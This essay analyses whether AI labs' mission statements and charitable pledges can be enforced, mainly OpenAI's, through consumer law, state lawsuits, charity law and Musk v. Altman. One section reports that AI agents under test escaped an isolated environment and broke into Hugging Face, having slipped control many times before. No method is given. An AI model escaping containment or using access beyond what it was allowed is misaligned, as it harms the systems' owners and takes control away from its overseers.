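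Winning would be difficult even for shareholders who qualified. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't reach a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, and no shareholder is known to have won a suit over the balancing duty since. That may be partly because few PBCs were large or listed until recently. But the test is so lenient that a board could usually defend itself by showing that it had discussed the public benefit and then chosen profit.

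Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the FTC, but not private citizens, take action against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had told users their messages would disappear even though recipients could easily keep them. That was a claim about the product that users could check, and the FTC generally ignores puffery. Its authority also mostly covers organisations run for profit, so it could more easily pursue OpenAI's public benefit corporation than the nonprofit that wrote the Charter.

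**State consumer law.** Each state has its own version of these rules, and some are considerably broader. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike in California over public statements defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories. Nike had made some of them in press releases and letters rather than advertisements. The state's supreme court ruled in 2002 that they were still commercial speech, which a state can penalise if it is misleading. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million.

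Kasky could sue without having lost anything, but Californian voters changed the law in 2004 so that private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business over AI agents that acted outside human control. The nonprofits will therefore need to show losses of their own. They may be able to, since California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue if it diverted staff time to counter an unlawful practice.

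Courts in Washington, D.C. have gone furthest toward allowing lawsuits over aspirational statements. The environmental group Earth Island Institute sued Coca-Cola there for presenting itself as sustainable while producing vast amounts of plastic waste. Coca-Cola replied that its statements were only aspirations. In 2024 the city's highest court let the case continue, reasoning that a company can mislead consumers through the overall impression it gives, even if many of its statements are about goals. The court didn't decide whether Coca-Cola had misled anyone. If other courts followed this approach, an AI lab's mission statement could help show that the lab gave consumers a misleading overall impression.

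### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. California adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

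A group of state attorneys general had already warned OpenAI in August that it might have broken the law. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), they mentioned consumer protection statutes and told the company to preserve its records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November.

Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about how it tests its models. In the introduction to the complaint, he singles out several assurances:

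- OpenAI had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in secure environments that they couldn't break out of.
- It kept experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight.

These are all safety claims, not mission statements, and OpenAI could call some of them puffery more easily than others. "Appropriate" and "robust" are matters of judgement, but "constant oversight" is much easier to test, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI learning about a two-day attack from the victim. These are California's summaries, though, so much will depend on OpenAI's exact words and on who saw them.

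California could win its case without proving deception, because it also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. In law, that means a condition that harms or endangers the community, and a company can create one without having said anything. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the general public as the victims, whereas most of the other states focus on ChatGPT's users. California wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits it made from them, and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

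OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that California seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also said that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other labs had the same problem, that might help OpenAI show that its testing was not unusually careless, but any false assurance it gave would still be false.

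### Other states, and the FTC

Florida used OpenAI's mission against it in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June. The state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy. Its first example is a passage from OpenAI's website that gives the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and then calls safety "core to our mission". Florida also describes OpenAI's 2015 line about being "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" as a promise that lasted until March 2019, when OpenAI created its capped-profit company.

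The mission sentence would be weak evidence by itself, because it is about AGI's effects on the world and would tell a parent little about whether to let a child use ChatGPT. But Florida presents it alongside advertisements aimed at families and Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It alleges that OpenAI's advertisements didn't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. This resembles the Papa John's case, in which specific claims gave a vague slogan a more definite meaning. If this argument fails, Florida has others. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the state's legal grounds.

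Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but shared lawyers and long passages of text. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states say the company created a façade of safety that included its largely abandoned nonprofit status, the age rating it gave its app, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

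The computing pledge is the most promising of these for the states, because they could check it against OpenAI's records. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. But breaking a promise isn't automatically deception, so the states would generally need evidence that OpenAI didn't intend to keep the pledge when it made it, or that it let people keep believing the pledge after it had abandoned it.

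The eight states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on developing self-improving AI until OpenAI can show that such AI shares human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Texas followed on 23 October with a suit that also names Altman personally and asks for a court-appointed expert to approve new models. OpenAI says it keeps improving its safeguards and that states should set rules for the whole industry, not just one company. All the cases are at an early stage, and the accusations remain unproven.

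The FTC is still gathering evidence. On 14 October it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, Curi reported for Axios in *Scoop* (2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and also covers safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A demand for evidence isn't an accusation, but the request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is interested in what the companies told people as well as what went wrong.

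### The vaguer the pledge, the safer the speaker

Suppose two labs have identical accidents. One had told the public only that it cared deeply about humanity. The other had falsely claimed that two engineers watch every test and can stop it within a minute. Customers and officials can sue only the second lab for deception, although it gave the public far more useful information about what it was supposed to be doing. Its lawyers will probably advise it to make vaguer statements, like the first lab's.

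The same pattern appears in OpenAI's own statements, although no court has ruled on any of them and the right-hand column is a prediction.

| Statement | Could a court test it? | Likely treatment in a deception case |
|---|---|---|
| AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | Hardly | Puffery, unless more specific claims surround it |
| "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Yes, against OpenAI's contracts | Actionable if OpenAI kept using it after it stopped being true |
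| 20% of computing power for safety research | Yes, against OpenAI's records | Actionable if OpenAI never meant to do it |
| Constant oversight of experimental models | Yes, against its monitoring logs | Actionable if false and important to the audience |

OpenAI cut the phrase about financial return from its 2024 tax filing. There is no evidence that it did so to avoid lawsuits, but the remaining sentence is much harder to use against the company.

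Courts have a good reason to protect vague statements. The court in the Hewlett-Packard case reasoned partly that if every failure to follow a code of conduct were fraud, companies would publish vaguer codes or none at all. But this protection also gives companies a reason to avoid details. Legislators can correct this by requiring companies to disclose them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own plans.

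### Does an unenforceable pledge still bind morally?

Courts often refuse to enforce a promise for reasons unrelated to whether it is binding. A lender who waits too long loses the right to sue, but the borrower still owes the money. A friend who promises you a lift to the airport is obliged to give it, though no judge would enforce the promise. Similarly, Delaware's 2% shareholding threshold limits who can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation, but it doesn't settle what the company owes to everyone else.

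A ruling that a statement is puffery is more relevant, because it implies that no reasonable person would have relied on the statement. If T. M. Scanlon is right that promises bind by giving people assurance, such a ruling is some evidence that a mission statement wasn't a promise. But judges in these cases are thinking about shoppers and investors. A researcher choosing an employer may reasonably take OpenAI's Charter very seriously, even if someone choosing a chatbot may reasonably ignore it.

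So a finding of puffery would count mainly against the mission sentence, which was already the weakest candidate for a promise, and much less against commitments such as the stop-and-assist clause. Winning this way would also be awkward for a lab, because it would have to argue that no reasonable person would rely on its mission. People could fairly remember that argument the next time the lab cited its mission as a reason to trust it.

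## What does charity law add, and who enforces it?

Consumer and securities law mostly deal with companies that mislead people, while charity law governs how property given for a particular purpose can be used. If a man leaves a museum $1 million to buy paintings, the museum owns the money but must use it for that purpose. It can't build a restaurant instead, even if the restaurant would attract more visitors and the man has no living relatives to complain.

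An ordinary company can abandon its stated mission if its directors and shareholders agree. A shoe company, for example, could sell its factories and go into banking. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders. It raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not For Private Gain's (2025) open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and its certificate irrevocably dedicated its property to charity. That dedication also covers whatever the nonprofit received in exchange for its property, including its shares in OpenAI's for-profit companies.

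California holds a charity strictly to its purpose. In 1977 a state appeals court ruled that the nonprofit Queen of Angels could not lease out its Los Angeles hospital and spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The clinics were charitable, but the nonprofit's purpose was to run a hospital. Delaware judges a charity's directors more like company directors, but its supreme court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that they have a special duty to advance the charity's goals and protect its assets.

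Directors can amend a charity's stated purpose, as OpenAI's did in 2020. But in California, property the charity already holds generally stays tied to the earlier purpose. To use that property for the new purpose, the charity needs legal grounds, usually cy-près (from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible").

### Cy-près, step by step

The details vary by state, but a court asked to redirect charitable property works through roughly these steps:

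1. It confirms that the property is dedicated to a particular charitable purpose.
2. It asks whether that purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If not, the request fails.
3. Under the older rule, it asks whether the donor had a general charitable aim or wanted this project and nothing else. Many states now presume a general aim.
4. It chooses a new purpose close to the original one.

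A Boston man who died in 1861 left money for the campaign against slavery. By the time his will reached the highest court in Massachusetts, the United States had abolished slavery, so in 1867 the court redirected the money to educating people who had been enslaved.

The second step is harder to pass than it looks. In 1975 Beryl Buck left oil shares worth around $10 million for charity in Marin County, one of the richest parts of California. Their value rose to more than $250 million, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, where it would probably have done more good. A judge refused in 1986 because Marin still had needs the money could meet, and a better use elsewhere didn't make the original one impracticable.

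OpenAI would probably have failed at the same step. Trying to make AGI benefit everyone is lawful, and nobody has shown it to be impossible. It is hardly wasteful, since any amount of money could be used to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI's best argument would have been the cost of computing power. But that cost only makes it impracticable for a charity to build AGI itself, and the Charter also counts helping others build it as success. A charity that couldn't afford to build AGI could still have paid for safety research or tested other labs' models. It might have had much less influence, but the Buck case suggests that this isn't enough to make its purpose impracticable.

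If governments banned AGI, the second step would be easy and the fourth would matter. A court would probably look first at work such as monitoring the ban or making existing AI safer. General grants for schools and hospitals would be a poor substitute.

OpenAI never asked a court to modify its purpose under the cy-près doctrine, because it maintains that its purpose hasn't changed. The dispute has therefore been about whether the nonprofit was giving away property or powers it needed to fulfill that purpose.

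### Why humanity can't sue

The beneficiary of a private trust can sue a dishonest trustee, but a charity's beneficiaries usually can't, because they are an indefinite group and any one of them could tie the charity up in lawsuits. OpenAI is an extreme case, with eight billion beneficiaries. The attorney general sues on the public's behalf instead, and can ask a court to block a transaction, recover misused assets or remove directors. California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets there, which is why two states reviewed OpenAI's plans.

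In a few cases, someone other than the attorney general can sue. In 1964 California's supreme court let a minority of trustees sue over a plan to turn their osteopathic college into a conventional medical school. An attorney general can also let a private person, called a relator, sue in the state's name. Elon Musk asked California for that status, and the state refused in April 2025.

### The health insurers of the 1990s

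The nonprofits that petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 wanted him to treat OpenAI as the state had treated health charities that became businesses in the 1990s. The best known of these, the nonprofit insurer Blue Cross of California, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993 and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. At first the state required no large payment to charity, because Blue Cross itself was still a nonprofit. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and when the conversion was completed in 1996, two new foundations received more than $3 billion in cash and shares.

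OpenAI rejected the comparison in a footnote to its May 2025 reply. It argued that no conversion was planned, because the nonprofit would stay in control, and that the earlier cases relied on statutes about health facilities that didn't apply to an AI company.

The second reason is sound as far as it goes. California has special rules for selling health charities and none for AI charities, so the attorney general had to rely on his general powers. The first reason is weaker. Blue Cross hadn't formally converted in 1993 either, and the public's claim turned out to depend on where the business and its value had gone. (OpenAI evidently respected the result. It had just appointed Robert Ross, who used to run one of the two Blue Cross foundations, to a commission advising it on philanthropy.)

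The precedent also has a limit that favours OpenAI's critics. A foundation can buy health care, so money was a reasonable substitute for a nonprofit insurer, but it is a much worse substitute for control of a leading AI lab if the charity's purpose is to influence how AGI turns out.

### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 agreements

Under OpenAI's original plan, announced on 27 December 2024, a PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, after reports of a planned restructuring.

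In its April 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain asked Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan. The letter relied heavily on Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he listed the features that kept OpenAI focused on its mission, including nonprofit control, capped profits and a rule that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The signatories asked why these safeguards had become obstacles in 2024. They also pointed out that the plan would weaken the attorneys general's authority over OpenAI, which came through the charity.

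In their petition of 9 April, the nonprofits argued that OpenAI had already failed to protect its charitable assets. They asked Bonta to have those assets valued and transferred to charities "fully independent of OpenAI".

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later its lawyers answered the petition. They argued that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its stakes in the for-profit, which it still held. They said it had transferred other assets to that company in 2019, but for a fair price set by an independent valuation, so nothing had been diverted. They also compared OpenAI to Mozilla, a foundation that owns the company behind the Firefox browser.

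This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI had given its assets away. A charity can sell a building at the market price, and the proceeds remain charitable. But the argument leaves out the value of control, which buyers normally pay extra for. It also became less complete in October, when the nonprofit gave up one of the stakes that OpenAI's lawyers had listed, the "residual" right to everything above the profit caps. In exchange, the nonprofit received its 26% of the PBC and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. Whether it lost a charitable asset therefore depends on whether the price was fair.

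Outsiders can't check the price because, as Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025, OpenAI hadn't disclosed the details of the caps or how many shares the warrant would bring. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion. The warrant pays out only if the shares rise at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make OpenAI worth roughly $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution.

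Moelis, the investment bank that advised the Delaware Department of Justice, analysed the deal. Bonta agreed not to object on the basis that the deal was financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit. Both officials published their terms on 28 October.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. These are the most important, with what was publicly known about each by autumn 2026:

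| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | PBC directors may consider only the mission | Written into the PBC's certificate; critics doubt it works in practice |
| PBC directors | The nonprofit alone appoints them, and can remove them | The nonprofit still has these powers |
| Safety and Security Committee | It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Two formal requests for delay |
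| Separate directors | A second director who serves only the nonprofit, within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| Resources | The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Annual report | The PBC reports publicly on its progress toward the mission | None known |
| Charter | The PBC publishes it as the principles it will use | Still on OpenAI's website |

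The safety rule is the most valuable of these because it overrides the directors' usual duty to weigh shareholders' interests. Its scope depends on what counts as a safety and security decision, which OpenAI hasn't explained publicly. Delaying a dangerous model clearly counts. Not For Private Gain objects that the rule doesn't expressly cover lobbying. A company could do more harm by lobbying against a safety law than by releasing a model a month early.

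The nonprofit's power over directors has two weak points. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. And the power comes from a special class of shares, which the agreement with the California Department of Justice allows the nonprofit's own board to give up. The nonprofit has to give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission, but this doesn't give him a veto. If he disagreed, he would have three weeks to study the deal and persuade a judge to stop it.

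The Charter term also differs between the states. Delaware requires the PBC to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. California requires the PBC only to "publish" the Charter, which its text describes as containing the principles the PBC will use. OpenAI can meet the California requirement by keeping the Charter on its website. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", so Delaware, at least, seems to expect more than publication.

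### The first year

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) graded OpenAI on all 20 terms, fairly mildly for a group that had fought the restructuring. It marked five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It listed three as possible breaches, one as partly met and one as uncertain. The other two, a second independent director and the annual report, weren't yet due.

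The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is the testimony of Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that he had met no pushback. His testimony counts against the view of Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or why. Postponing two releases by a week would be much weaker evidence of control than blocking a model the company badly wanted to sell.

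The nonprofit's board has also tested its power once, with a discouraging result. It dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to quit.

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published that October, accepts that his appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. But California requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant the directors of October 2025, appointing a newcomer wasn't enough, and one of those directors should have left the PBC's board. Delaware asked only for two directors who don't serve on both boards, and OpenAI has those.

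The larger problem is that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so Kolter and Christiano can easily be outvoted. When the nonprofit votes on removing a PBC director, most of the voters are judging themselves or their closest colleagues. OpenAI agreed to train these directors every year in their separate duties, which may help a director who is confused about which duty applies but does little for one who would lose money or friends by following it. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The *Report Card* also points to a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo had personal stakes.

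The nonprofit may also lack the staff to oversee the PBC. Kolter's committee consists of part-time directors overseeing a company that releases new models every few months. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for the nonprofit full time on overseeing the PBC, and in September the nonprofit still had no chief executive. It isn't known whether the committee heard about the escapes by AI agents that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If its chairman sees it that way, the nonprofit is unlikely to build a strong oversight staff unless the attorneys general insist.

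The nonprofit has done more as a grantmaker. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in areas such as curing diseases and preparing society for AI. That is about half a percent of its stake in OpenAI, which was then worth close to $200 billion. Private foundations have to pay out around 5% of their assets a year, but this rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is a public charity.

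The first annual report had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in early September, and it seems not to have appeared since, although the anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October. The agreement requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that it isn't late. That would be a poor argument for a company with nothing to hide, because the report could resolve most of its critics' questions.

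OpenAI says in *Built to benefit everyone*, its account of the restructuring, that the nonprofit's control keeps the mission "at the center". The record so far supports the more modest claim that the nonprofit has real legal powers and has used one of them at least twice. Most of the people who hold those powers also sit on the board they are supposed to control. Critics haven't shown that these directors put profit before safety in any particular decision, but they also haven't had access to the papers that would show whether the directors did.

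### Is an attorney general a good guardian for humanity?

On paper, the attorneys general are well equipped. Their agreements entitle them to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, and disputes under California's agreement go to a court in San Francisco. Bonta also consented on the condition that OpenAI had left out no important facts. If OpenAI did leave any out, he could argue that he is free to object.

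Bonta's office has had a harder time getting information from OpenAI than their agreement suggests. OpenAI promised the office "timely information about its operations" at meetings held at least every quarter. By the end of September 2026, Bonta had served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the lawsuit that followed in November, he complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

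In that suit, the first serious test, charity law was less useful to Bonta than laws that apply to any business. He named the nonprofit as a defendant, but the statutes listed on the suit's first page concern unfair competition and public nuisance, not charities. Those statutes let him challenge what the company did. Under charity law, he would probably have had to prove that the nonprofit's directors had failed in their duties, which would have required knowing what they were told and when.

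An attorney general's office may also lack the resources to oversee an AI lab. It handles consumer fraud, criminal appeals and much else, and few of its lawyers can judge whether a frontier model is safe to release. OpenAI's nonprofit has to pay for Bonta's outside experts only when they review the major transactions that require 21 days' notice, so the agreement doesn't make OpenAI pay for them to examine an ordinary safety decision.

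Politics can also influence enforcement, because attorneys general are elected and large companies bring their states jobs and taxes. The first term of California's agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there. Bonta listed this among his achievements, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets, in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A Californian politician can sensibly want this, but it does nothing for a farmer in Malawi, and every such concession uses up bargaining power that could have gone toward the mission. Delaware also has an interest, since it earns much of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. The Office of Senator Chris Coons praised the deal partly for reinforcing the state's position in corporate governance.

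Rivals lobby as well. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Meta may have been right about the law, but as a competitor it had an obvious interest in keeping OpenAI short of capital.

Still, the nonprofit kept a good part of its control over the business, largely because two state officials, Bonta and Jennings, pressed for it. Under the December 2024 plan it would have lost that control. But if Bonta or a successor loses interest, people outside California can't vote him out.

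California could reduce that risk without a new law. Bonta could let an independent watchdog sue as a relator if the state lacked the time or will to sue. He had good reason to refuse Musk, who owns a competing AI company, but that reason wouldn't apply to a watchdog with no stake in the industry. Kolter and Christiano might also be able to sue as directors, as the college trustees did in 1964, if a court applied California's rule to a Delaware charity.

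## What is owed to the donors, staff and governments who relied on the missions?

An attorney general enforces a charity's purpose on behalf of the whole public. But some people relied on what OpenAI said about itself when they gave it money, turned down better-paid jobs to work there, or decided not to fight it in court. They may have complaints of their own, even if OpenAI never promised them anything.

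### Duties that arise without a promise

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon sets out two principles that are weaker than his Principle F, which covers deliberate assurances. The principle of due care requires people not to lead others into reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, when the others could lose a good deal by relying on those expectations. The principle of loss prevention requires anyone who has created an expectation, deliberately or carelessly, to take reasonable steps to keep the other person from losing by it.

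Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he drives into town every Saturday and that she is welcome to come. He hasn't promised anything. But if he is thinking of moving away and hears that she is about to sell her car, he should tell her he may move. If she has already sold it, he should give her as much notice as he can, and perhaps pay for a few taxis if he has to leave suddenly, but he doesn't have to stay. If he had promised to drive her every Saturday for a year, notice and taxi money would be enough only if she agreed.

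American law has a similar idea called promissory estoppel, which lets courts enforce some promises that aren't contracts when someone has acted on them. In an early case, a Nebraska man gave his granddaughter, a bookkeeper, a note for $2,000 so that she wouldn't have to work, and she gave up her job. He died without paying, and in 1898 the state's supreme court made his estate pay. Courts can also award less than the speaker promised. A Wisconsin baker sold his business because a supermarket chain kept assuring him of a franchise. In 1965 the state's supreme court let him recover what he had lost by relying on the chain, but not the profits he had hoped to make.

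Promissory estoppel is narrower than Scanlon's two principles because it requires an actual promise, which in California has to be clear and unambiguous.

| Duty | When it applies | What the speaker owes |
|---|---|---|
| Due care | Someone could reasonably misread the speaker's plans and lose by it | Honesty, and a correction if the speaker notices the mistake |
| Loss prevention | The speaker has led someone to count on a course of action | A timely warning, compensation, or performance if nothing less would prevent the loss |
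| Promissory estoppel | Someone reasonably acted on a clear promise, as the speaker should have expected | Often the other person's losses, sometimes the promised thing itself |
| Principle F | The speaker deliberately gave an assurance that the other person wanted | Performance, unless the other person agrees otherwise |

OpenAI warned in the Charter that it would publish less, and in March 2019 it announced the capped-profit company. These notices largely met its duty to prevent losses to later donors and recruits, but did much less for people who had already given their money or work.

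### What Musk gave, and what he knew

Elon Musk is the only donor known to have sued OpenAI. The best figure for his gifts is about $38 million, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers included among the undisputed facts in her ruling of 15 January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). That total is made up of $12.7 million for office rent and about $25 million in quarterly payments, and it is nearly 30% of the $130.5 million that OpenAI raised from donors. Musk's lawyers once put his gifts at $44 million, and OpenAI has said they came to less than $45 million.

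In September 2017 Musk, tired of arguing with the other founders about OpenAI's structure, wrote that he would stop funding it until they had made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for their start-up. Sam Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk had asked for a promise, but Altman described only his feelings, and by Philip Pettit's test he could later say that those had changed.

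Altman's reply was probably too vague for promissory estoppel, but due care doesn't depend on a promise. Musk had just told the founders that his money depended on their answer. In November 2017, after a meeting with Musk, Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit. He also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". If Brockman and Altman were already leaning toward a for-profit, they owed it to Musk to tell him so plainly.

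The table splits Musk's gifts by what he knew at the time, to help show how much he gave in reliance on these assurances. It assumes that he paid the last $10 million or so evenly.

| Period | Gifts, roughly | What Musk knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to February 2018 | $28 million | OpenAI's founding statements and, from September 2017, the private assurances |
| February 2018 to March 2019 | $4 million | The same, plus draft terms for a for-profit company, which Altman sent him in August 2018 |
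| March 2019 to September 2020 | $6 million | OpenAI's public announcement of the capped-profit company |

Most of Musk's money came before the private assurances, as OpenAI pointed out in court, so for that money he has to rely on what OpenAI said when it started. OpenAI also spent much of it while still an ordinary nonprofit that published its research, so for a few years he got roughly what he had paid for. His better complaint is about what the money built, because in 2019 the nonprofit moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property, and all its employees, to the new company.

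For the last $6 million or so of Musk's donations, OpenAI can say that it warned him. Altman sent him the draft terms and then a draft of the announcement, and Musk answered neither. After the announcement, Musk asked only that Altman make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit. But the warning left out a lot. Altman told Musk that investors understood they "should never expect a profit", although the company's profit cap was above $250 billion. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman gave Musk the details of the cap or told him how much the nonprofit had transferred.

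### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk first sued in California state court in February 2024, with claims that included promissory estoppel. He withdrew that case in June and sued again in federal court in August, with a different set of claims.

Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's restructuring during his lawsuit. In March 2025 she refused. She called it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust at all, so he hadn't shown that he was likely to win. But she took the possible harm to the public seriously and offered an early trial.

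OpenAI (2025) then moved to have the main claims thrown out before trial, arguing that Musk had no right to sue, had created no trust, hadn't justifiably relied on anyone's statements, and had sued too late. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that none of these arguments justified ending the case without a trial.

Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning on the right to sue matters to other donors too. Until fairly recently, the standard summary of American trust law said that donating to a charitable trust didn't by itself give someone the right to sue to enforce it. The 2012 version says that it does, and she found that California courts follow that version. She also cited a 2005 case in which a California appeals court let a foundation sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that it had paid for at UCLA. The university had taken the money but hadn't appointed someone who met the foundation's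 conditions.

OpenAI also made the more technical argument that Musk had no claim to enforce because he gave most of the money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard. The donor takes a tax deduction at once and later advises the firm which charity to pay, but the money legally belongs to the firm. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Musk had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She reasoned that if donors lost their right to sue by using such a fund, a large share of charitable gifts would be harder to enforce. That seems right, since a charity's duties could otherwise depend on which account a donor used.

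Gonzalez Rogers left for trial the central question of whether Musk's donations to OpenAI created a trust. A gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create one, but a gift for a specific purpose can. Musk said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source. OpenAI said he gave it for general use. At that stage Gonzalez Rogers had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, so her ruling meant only that his case was strong enough to go to trial.

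Musk had to prove reliance for his fraud claims, and Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence was mixed. Musk had testified that he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" in 2017, yet he kept paying the rent after the others reassured him. He dropped the fraud claims shortly before the trial, according to Particle.news' *Musk v. OpenAI Heads to Trial After Judge Narrows Case*, so reliance was no longer at issue. His remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense.

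Musk asked for up to $134 billion to be paid to OpenAI's nonprofit and for Altman and Brockman to be removed. The full sum is about 3,500 times what he gave, and no theory of reliance could support it. He was claiming OpenAI's gains, on the view that they should have gone to the charity.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he hadn't understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. For the charitable trust claim, the jurors had to decide whether he knew, or should have known, before August 2021.

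No court has decided the merits. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits and did not reach the accusations. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its word or that it stole a charity, as Musk alleged. It is also compatible with Musk having relied on OpenAI throughout, because he made his last payment in September 2020, eleven months before the August 2021 cut-off.

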